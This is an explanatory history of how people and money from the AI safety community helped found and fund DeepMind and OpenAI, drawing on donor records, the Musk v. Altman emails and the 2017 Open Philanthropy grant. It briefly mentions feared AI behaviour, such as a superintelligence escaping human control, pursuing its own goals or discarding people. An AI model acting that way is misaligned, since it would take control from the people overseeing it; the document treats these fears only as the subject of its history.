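# Shared founders and funders between frontier AI companies and the AI safety community

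## The AI safety community and the question of independent support

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, online forums and donors that formed from about 2000 around the concern that advanced AI might escape human control. Its technical branch, alignment research, tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. For most of its first fifteen years the community was tiny, and many professional AI developers doubted that it had any real science to offer. Today the frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models of their time) hire alignment researchers themselves, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each run teams of them.

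Supporters of the field often cite these teams as proof that it was right. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that did much to start the field, said roughly the same thing about its influence when it closed in 2024: topics that had once barely survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department" were now the business of leading AI labs and government agencies. An influential field can still be wrong, but readers easily take such a statement as evidence that the field was right.

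The companies' agreement with the AI safety community's arguments is weaker evidence for those arguments than agreement from outsiders would be, though it may still count for something. People who already feared advanced AI, and who in several cases already funded research on it, helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic or provided some of their first funding. How much this weakens the evidence depends on the particular people, sums and dates, beginning with the handful of organisations that made up the community before 2015.

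### The organisations before 2015 and their donors

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who each founded an institute. It distinguishes the field from AI ethics, a research tradition concerned with present harms such as biased systems.

Yudkowsky's organization came first. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. It was still small in 2014, when it received $1,237,557 in contributions and grew from one full-time technical researcher to four, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

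A few technology entrepreneurs supplied much of the money. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), which covers the twelve months from March 2013, lists $525,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer, $250,000 from Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist and PayPal co-founder, and $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype developer. Those three gifts make up a little over half of the total. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists lifetime gifts of about $1.63 million each from Thiel's foundation and Tallinn. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which does not appear among the main donors of 2013 and 2014, has since given $15.9 million.

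MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of the 35 or so who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and four more named his Harry Potter fan fiction. The institute reported that it still found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent a lot of time around ideas about AI risk, human extinction, rationality or effective altruism (a movement that seeks the ways of giving and working that do the most good). It decided to steer newcomers towards those circles first and ask for money later. These donors were all once strangers to the cause, so the arguments evidently persuaded them. But they had read a great deal of those arguments, usually as Yudkowsky wrote them, so their support is quite different from the judgement of a disinterested expert.

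The Future of Humanity Institute had broader interests and more outside money. Bostrom, a philosopher, started it at Oxford in 2005. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the money came from James Martin, a philanthropist who gave the university more than £70 million that year, a small portion of which went to Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), who worked at the institute and admits that his history is therefore not unbiased, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had three salaried researchers besides its director in its early years. Between 2005 and 2016, 60 percent of its funding came from the Oxford school that Martin endowed, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin, and 20 percent from private donors.

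Those sums are not evidence of outside endorsement of alignment research. Amlin wanted to know whether the whole insurance industry might be relying on the same flawed catastrophe models, and the institute's first big project dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to the institute's work only from about 2011, after Bostrom's chapter on it outgrew the book he had planned. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought concern about AI to a general audience. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke.

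Much of the community met on LessWrong. The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Sandberg counts among the Oxford institute's early outreach projects and for which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, and he taught people to reason better partly in the hope of building a culture that would produce more researchers. LessWrong opened in February 2009, was busiest between 2011 and 2013, and at its peak drew more than 15,000 pageviews a day. MIRI's donors paid for the forum indirectly, because Yudkowsky worked for MIRI, which listed his popular writing among its own outreach.

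The forum's 2014 census, published as *2014 Survey Results*, drew 1,503 replies and gives some idea of who its readers were. Of the respondents, 28.1 percent called themselves effective altruists. Only 42 people, 2.8 percent, gave AI as their profession, while another 477 worked with computers in some practical capacity. Opinion on AI risk was divided even among these readers. Asked to pick from a list of global catastrophic risks, 16.2 percent chose unfriendly AI and 20.6 percent chose an engineered pandemic.

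Effective altruism began with ordinary charity and later came to rank AI risk high among causes. According to a history on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, set up the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 with money from colleagues. In November 2009, two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, a society for people who pledge part of their income. Within a year it had 64 members and $21 million in pledges. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when the founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism needed an umbrella body for this society and a careers charity. The size of the movement by 2014 is unknown. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* could only go to places where effective altruists were expected to be found, and it warns that some groups were probably overrepresented.

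Open Philanthropy connected the movement's ideas with a very large fortune. By its own account, it began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) announced the new name in August 2014 and described it as only a brand, with no staff formally its own. Its giving became large later, and Coefficient Giving (2025) put the total across all causes since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Its big AI safety grants came after 2015. They included one to OpenAI in 2017 and two to the Future of Humanity Institute, of £1.6 million and £13.3 million, which made it that institute's most important funder.

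Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. They included the physicist Max Tegmark and Tallinn, who was already giving to MIRI. The institute launched at MIT in May, and in early January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico, as Future of Life Institute's *Our history* records. Later that month Elon Musk gave it $10 million to distribute as research grants. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) quoted a description of the institute as "volunteer-run", which suggests it had been working on a small scale until then. Open Philanthropy also funded the grant programme, for reasons set out in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

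Musk's gift was several times what the whole field had been spending in a year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated the total for 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The estimate covers organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines, which is the right group to measure for tracing shared origins. It leaves out mainstream work such as software verification, some of which may have been just as relevant to making AI safe. The field had so few funders that a handful of wealthy people could easily support both it and the companies. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all funded the field and, at one time or another, invested in or donated to a frontier AI company.

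### What would count as independent support

A company has a founding tie if one of its founders, first-round investors or early major donors already belonged to the AI safety community or funded its work when they became involved with the company. Tallinn's investments create founding ties because he had already donated to MIRI, but an investor who took up AI safety five years after buying shares in an AI company would not create one.

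Adoption is a company's use of a method or policy that came from alignment research. For example, a company has adopted such a method if it trains its products on human judgements of which outputs are better, a technique that alignment researchers helped to develop. Praise, funding and a chief executive's signature on an open letter about extinction do not count. This excludes a good deal of weak evidence, since changing how a product works can take far more money and effort than signing a letter.

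External validation is support for a field's claims from parties whose judgement does not derive from that field. The origin of someone's judgement can be harder to establish than who pays their salary. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the keynote address at a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in 2013. He had made his name in mainstream AI research, so his support arguably counts as external validation. Support from a researcher who learned the subject on LessWrong and now works on it at a large company does not count, however able the researcher is and however independent the employer looks.

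Companies' behaviour carries so much weight in these arguments partly because the field has few other outside checks to cite. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) searched ten alignment papers for an independent replication, a third-party audit or a hostile test by an outside team. None of the ten cited one for its central claim. This is only a rough indication, because one person read just ten papers (the confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs up to 27.8 percent) and a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to carry out. Still, researchers with few independent checks to cite will be tempted to cite companies' adoption of their work instead.

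### Outsiders persuaded, or insiders building companies

On one reading of the history, AI developers with no prior commitment to AI safety met the arguments, or ran into the problems in their own systems, and concluded that alignment research was worthwhile. If so, their adoption of it is external validation in the full sense. The community certainly tried to persuade such outsiders. Sandberg recalls that members of the Future of Humanity Institute began publishing regularly at AI conferences, partly in response to practitioners who doubted that there was any science in AI safety, and the Puerto Rico meeting was aimed at much the same audience.

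On the other reading, people who already held the community's views started or financed AI developers and then hired people to work on alignment. They would have done so whether or not the field's claims were true, so the hiring adds little support for those claims.

Early staffing figures lend this second reading some support. AI Impacts put DeepMind's technical safety group at the equivalent of three to four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI's and Google Brain's at 0.5 to 1.5 each. Several key researchers had come to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. By the same estimate, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, so the field's measured spending would rise without anyone new having joined. Part of the apparent growth in industry alignment work is therefore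 higher pay for the same people. These numbers rest on conversations and hearsay about hiring, and they don't cover researchers who joined in later years, when the teams grew far beyond a few people.

A single company can partly fit both readings. Musk gave OpenAI a founding tie to the safety community, since he had funded the Future of Life Institute's grants in January 2015 and helped start OpenAI that December. But he had made his name in cars and rockets, and someone or something had first persuaded him to take AI risk seriously. Companies also change after they are founded. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which put a firm from outside the community in charge of a laboratory with roots in it. Engineers who have never heard of MIRI may keep a training method that an insider introduced because customers prefer the resulting product. The customers' preference is real evidence about the method's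 usefulness, not about the community's views on AI risk.

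## How worry about AI risk led to DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI both began with people who thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous and decided to build it themselves. DeepMind started in London in 2010. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015, largely because its founders did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to develop advanced AI alone. Only some of each company's founders and investors came from the AI safety community, and those who did also had other motives.

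### DeepMind's founders and first investors

Much of the worry at DeepMind came from Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. Before the company existed, he wrote about machines far more intelligent than people, notably in his 2008 doctoral thesis, and about how dangerous they might be. He then did research at University College London, where he got to know Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who had retrained as a neuroscientist. They bonded over their concern about the danger at a lecture in 2009. In 2011, after DeepMind was founded, Legg told LessWrong readers that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

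Hassabis also had a scientific ambition that did not depend on fear of AI. In an interview at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jonathan Levin reminded him of his 2010 plan to solve intelligence and then everything else, and Hassabis replied that its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well". His choices at Google also suggest this ambition. People familiar with the matter say that he treated a Nobel Prize as one of DeepMind's business objectives (he shared one in 2024), and that he surprised staff by not prioritizing a financial trading project that had reached exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock.

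DeepMind's founders found their first investor, Peter Thiel, through the AI safety community. In August 2010, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit and approached Thiel there. MIRI, then under a different name, ran the conference, and Thiel supported it and was one of MIRI's main donors. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, played a role in the introduction.

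Thiel was already funding AI safety work when he invested in DeepMind, so his money directly ties the company's founding to the safety community. The community also helped the founders reach him through the Singularity Summit, when few investors in 2010 would have listened to a pitch for general machine intelligence. Without the Summit, they might have found another backer eventually, but probably not as soon.

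Jaan Tallinn played a smaller part in DeepMind than people often suppose. He has corrected the claim that he and Thiel funded it from the start. His fund stayed out of the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Tallinn belonged to the AI safety community by then, so his stake does link that community to DeepMind, but a shareholder of that size can do little more than advise the founders.

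Elon Musk also bought a stake in DeepMind before its sale to Google. He said in 2014 that he cared less about the return than about keeping an eye on AI, which he thought could turn out badly. He did not make his first large gift to the safety field, $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's grants, until January 2015, so his DeepMind shares do not count as a founding tie. He is better described as an outsider who began to worry about AI risk at about the time he was getting to know DeepMind, and who later brought that worry to OpenAI.

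Others involved in DeepMind had no known tie to the safety community. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was a friend of Hassabis's family who had helped to set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and had worked on social policy. DeepMind also looked like a good investment to people who had never heard of MIRI. Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, invested for a return, as it did in many other technology startups.

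### The conditions of the sale to Google

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders made it a condition of the sale that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and that a board would oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's AI. Facebook had also shown interest, which gave the founders some bargaining power, and they used part of it to get these terms. This is better evidence of sincere concern than anything they said in interviews, because founders who only talked about safety would have had no reason to bargain for it. It is still modest evidence, since a buyer can easily promise to set up a board.

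By later accounts, the board met only once, in August 2015, with Musk as host. Four months later, he helped launch OpenAI.

DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to win back some independence. In 2021 Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the negotiations. According to The Verge Today's summary, one of the founders' ideas was a legal structure like that of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had invested. The founders seem to have had few options left, since they had sold the company and the only board that might have taken their side had stopped meeting.

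The founders' position has weakened further in 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was giving up his role as chief executive to become the unit's chairman. A Google spokesperson described this as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three anonymous DeepMind engineers described it as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Three unhappy engineers are too few to represent a laboratory of thousands, but their account is consistent with the failed negotiations of 2021.

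Google has also moved away from the ban on military use. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned from the company and said he had tried and failed to stop it from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on LessWrong, compares that agreement with the 2014 terms of sale and calls the story a cautionary tale. The founders' worry shaped those terms but had much less effect on what Google did ten years later.

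### Altman, Musk and the fear of Google

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, when he began to think about an AI laboratory. Fortune (2025) reported his recollection that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In the same article, he recalled that he "stalked" Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher on neural networks, to persuade him to join. By this account, Altman wanted to build AGI before he wrote to Musk about doing it safely.

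Altman also feared superintelligence, writing in a blog post in early 2015 that it might learn to survive and improve itself without people and then discard them. The NonZero Newsletter points out that the same post named a great attraction of building a superintelligence, which was that it might help people upload themselves and live forever in computers. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* says that Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI safety field's best-known book, and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. As far as anyone has shown, Altman neither donated to the field nor belonged to its institutes.

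*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Altman's first email to Musk about AI, dated 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would gather many of the top fifty or so researchers, pay them like startup employees and hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

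The plan rests on the claim that nobody can stop AI development. If governments or researchers could slow it down, a second well-funded laboratory would mostly speed it up. Altman also assumed that a new group would handle the technology more safely than Google, and he gave Musk no argument for that. People in the safety community disputed both assumptions as soon as OpenAI appeared.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people, build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Altman wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". He suggested that five people govern the laboratory: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Moskovitz was already the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, so one of the proposed overseers was a funder of the safety field. He never took a seat, but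 Open Philanthropy made OpenAI a grant in 2017.

Altman also had a letter on AI regulation, and he told Musk that the right plan was to hold it back until the laboratory was running. He would then publish it as someone already working on AI and thinking about what limits the world needed. This was a reasonable tactic for getting a hearing, but it delayed the call for limits.

By November OpenAI's founders planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote, so the founders would hold most of the seats. Unlike the limits DeepMind's founders had tried to place on a buyer, this rule would restrict the founders themselves.

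Altman and Musk worried about DeepMind in the months around OpenAI's launch. On 11 December 2015, the day of the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers, and asked whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February Musk estimated a more than 10 percent chance that DeepMind would create what he called a "deep mind" within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

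Hassabis competed just as keenly for staff. Musk later described the recruitment of Sutskever, who was then at Google, as a struggle between himself and Hassabis, and he saw OpenAI as a counterweight to Google's power in AI (Fortune, 2023). Both men took the danger from AI seriously, yet they were competing for the researcher most likely to bring it closer. Their shared worry gave them no reason to trust each other, and it probably made each more anxious to build advanced AI first.

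### The pledge and the money that arrived

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments when it launched. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had drafted the announcement with a much smaller sum in mind. On 22 November 2015, Musk replied that they needed a far bigger number than $100 million to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion, said the commitment was real and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

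The founders chose the figure more to attract recruits than to match any estimate of what safe AI would cost. Musk described the purpose of the text in much the same way, writing to Altman on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft of the opening paragraphs, Musk wrote of spreading AI widely so that its power did not concentrate in a few hands, and Altman kept that idea in his revision. Neither man mentioned in his version that AI might escape human control, though both had been worrying about it all year. Such a warning would have put off some of the researchers they hoped to hire.

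OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion pledged. OpenAI says Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and its other donors together gave over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The total is about $135 million, or between an eighth and a seventh of the pledge. The shortfall is less serious than it sounds, because the announcement had warned that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in its first few years. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an exhibit published by Tech Emails, and Musk's total also fell well short of that $60 million.

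News reports of the trial put Musk's gifts to OpenAI at $38 million. That is more than twenty times AI Impacts' estimate of what the entire AI safety field spent in 2014, and nearly four times what Musk gave to the field. A wealthy person who feared AI in 2015 could have paid for every existing alignment researcher many times over.

Other early support came from companies with commercial reasons. Microsoft wanted well-known customers for its cloud service. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and asked it in return to evaluate Microsoft's software and help promote the service. None of the draft terms concerned safety. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Four days later Microsoft had dropped the promotion and offered $50 million of computing without conditions.

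### Fear of AI and fear of its owner

The founders of OpenAI wrote to one another mainly about who would own advanced AI, while the safety community's central concern was that an AI might pursue its own goals outside anyone's control. A person can hold both worries, but they lead to different policies. Someone who fears a monopoly wants more laboratories and open research, but someone who fears losing control of AI may want fewer laboratories and more secrecy.

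In April 2016, a New York Times reporter asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears about AI hysterical. Musk answered that powerful technologies can do both good and harm, and that people should approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it. He said that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI for that reason.

The safety community objected almost immediately. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent unnamed in the court papers told Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The correspondent sent a post from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the LessWrong community, and Musk passed it on to his co-founders.

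Sutskever replied within the hour that the blog's author was worried about a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly once it reaches a certain level. If that happens, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open publication makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever accepted this reasoning and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. For the time being, he preferred to share everything because that helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

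This exchange is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's founders took the community's arguments seriously. Sutskever restated the objection fairly and changed his long-term plan to meet it, but he kept the policy that the critic had called dangerous because he thought it would help with hiring. His forecast about secrecy was also right, since OpenAI became much less open as its models improved.

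Brockman defended openness differently that March, when Wired's fact checker asked whether OpenAI wanted to put the most sophisticated AI possible into as many hands as possible. He replied that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if each owner can control his own AI. Alignment research exists because people in the field doubted that, and in their view many uncontrolled systems are no safer than one.

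In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a memo listing what OpenAI needed to be in "the business of building safe AGI". It had to have the best AI results every year, increase its graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list did not include safety research. Sutskever treated leading the field as the main safety measure, because he thought the leader would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

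OpenAI's staffing was consistent with the memo. AI Impacts' rough estimate of its safety staff at the end of 2016 equals 1 to 3 percent of the 55 people who worked there in July 2017. Even if the true number were three times as high, safety would still have been a minor part of the work at a laboratory whose founders had called it a first-class requirement.

Later in 2017, OpenAI's founders began to fear that one of their own could monopolize AGI. They had agreed that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted control of the for-profit company that would replace it. According to notes that his associate Shivon Zilis sent him in August, Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable condition, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. In September, Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So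 do we," and objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

### What the lawsuit settled

Musk's lawsuit made most of these messages public. He accused Altman and Altman's top deputy of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

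The verdict depended on whether Musk had met the three-year deadline for claiming breach of a charitable trust. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on profits. The judge had twice refused to end the case before trial because the two sides disagreed about these facts.

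The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to the verdict form cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They made no finding about whether the founders had meant what they said in 2015. Anyone judging the founders' motives has to rely on the emails, which need to be read with care because lawyers on both sides and OpenAI itself chose which ones to publish. Altman was also writing to a rich man whose fears he knew, which gave him a reason to stress safety and the threat from Google. His blog post is useful evidence because he published it months before he approached Musk.

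The founding documents reveal little about who cared more about the mission. OpenAI has correctly stressed that Musk questioned the nonprofit structure three weeks before the launch and thought that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. This weakens his claim that he donated to a charity that others then betrayed. But he was worried that mixing nonprofit salaries with Y Combinator shares would muddle the researchers' incentives. Nobody in the exchange suggested that the legal form would affect AI safety.

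At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Altman had given Musk almost the same reason for starting the laboratory in 2015. Rivalry with Google is the only motive that appears at every stage, from the first email to the trial.

### The researchers who came for other reasons

Brockman and Sutskever had no known tie to the safety community before 2015. Brockman was organising the company, and his emails deal mostly with pay, hiring and public messages. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a "neutral group" that would appeal to the research community. Sutskever came from the centre of mainstream AI research. By 2016 he could state the hard-takeoff argument accurately and found it somewhat persuasive. This gives the argument a little outside support, because he did not owe his standing or earlier opinions to the safety community.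 It would count for more if he had reached that view before joining a laboratory whose other founders already held it.

Pay is another clue to what the early researchers wanted. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year and added $100,000 the day after the launch. In February 2016, Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, about $1.25 million a year, and that Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, a researcher OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Brockman later said that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by leaving Google.

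Researchers who gave up that much money to join OpenAI clearly wanted something else. It could have been safety, but it could equally have been the freedom to publish, the company of other very good researchers, or the chance to be early at something historic. Altman told Musk on launch day that the team was cheerfully saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, which sounds like loyalty to a cause. The launch announcement described that cause as AI for the benefit of everyone, and a researcher could support it without ever having thought about a machine escaping control.

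Safety was therefore a real motive at the start of both companies, and Legg and Musk, who held it most strongly, did a great deal to create them. It was seldom anyone's only motive. Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence, Altman wanted to build AGI and feared it, and Musk wanted above all to keep DeepMind from winning. Without the worry about AI risk, Hassabis would very probably still have gone ahead, and Altman may well have too. It is much harder to imagine Musk putting $38 million into a nonprofit AI laboratory if he had thought AI was harmless.

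### Yudkowsky's part in both companies

Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Altman has also credited him as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator. The remark is plausible, since Altman had no need to flatter him and Yudkowsky had spent years arguing in public that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else, at a time when few AI researchers would discuss it. Yudkowsky, however, wants AI progress to slow almost to nothing.

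Yudkowsky has written that nothing else Musk has done could make up for the harm of launching OpenAI. He thinks AI researchers had begun to cooperate on safety, and the launch turned the subject into a contest over which group would own the technology. The emails support his claim about the contest, but it is less clear how much cooperation there was to lose, since Google had already bought DeepMind and DeepMind's ethics board had met only once.

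He himself argued that machines could become far more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, and that this would probably kill everyone unless somebody first solved a very hard technical problem. A reader could accept the first claim and treat the second as a reason to hurry, so that the right people would build such machines first. Altman reasoned roughly this way in his email of May 2015. The safety community made the prospect of superintelligence believable to some of the people most able to pursue it, but could not ensure that they also accepted its advice.

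Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind's first year, but by September 2025 he was telling a private audience that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop all science. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes recordings in which he gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

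## The 2017 Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it of $30 million, paid over three years at $10 million a year. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. Open Philanthropy had already funded work at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute's research grants, so the grant gave OpenAI an early major donor in common with the AI safety community.

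OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a board seat instead (Open Philanthropy 2017). OpenAI could spend general support on any of its work, most of which at the time aimed to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy therefore gave up control over how its money was spent and gained a say in how OpenAI was run.

Karnofsky had come to the subject slowly. In 2014 he told people from MIRI that he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa but saw no such path for the far future. He explained his change of mind to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2023, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He attributed more than half of the change to spending longer on the question and nearly half to progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The community therefore won him over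 partly through years of conversation with its members and partly because of events it did not control.

### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with companies and laboratories that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art and were openly trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria. A third candidate, the startup Vicarious, published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to judge.

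Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to do some good, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would argue for high-quality basic research, careful study of the policy problems that AI might cause, and alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". He would also try to connect OpenAI with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy was also funding.

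Open Philanthropy intended the grant partly to make work on AI safety more legitimate. It wrote that laboratories like OpenAI would probably be essential for "raising the general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk". It also argued that a partnership with one laboratory could increase safety work at others, because researchers elsewhere would take the subject more seriously and people who wanted to work on it would have better career options.

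Open Philanthropy announced this intention publicly, and there is nothing dishonest in it. Talented people avoid subjects that their colleagues laugh at, so a new field has to become respectable to attract good researchers. But the intention limits what an observer can learn. If a funder pays partly to make an idea look respectable, and the idea then looks more respectable, that is mainly evidence that the plan worked. OpenAI's own request for safety funding is somewhat better evidence of interest because it came before the offer, though some of OpenAI's researchers already belonged to the funder's circle.

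Open Philanthropy also had to explain why it was backing a laboratory whose founding message it had disagreed with. OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this could prove a good or bad strategy, since some breakthroughs, for example, might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. It cited the Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?*, but by March 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI. Sutskever had already conceded the point in private after reading the same blog, so Open Philanthropy was right about the founders' views.

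Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI much more than it had given any other group working on AI risk, and it expected this to surprise readers. Its main argument was that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would fairly likely have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect, and it thought a place inside OpenAI would prepare it for many possible futures better than funding any one line of research.

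### The funder, its advisers and its grantee

Near the end of its write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The two apparently knew each other before Open Philanthropy existed, since Moskovitz has thanked Daniela for "luring" Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna.

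Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates largely because of the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. Their involvement probably did no harm, because Open Philanthropy also consulted safety organisations and other AI laboratories, and few people in 2017 would have left OpenAI off a short list of ambitious ones.

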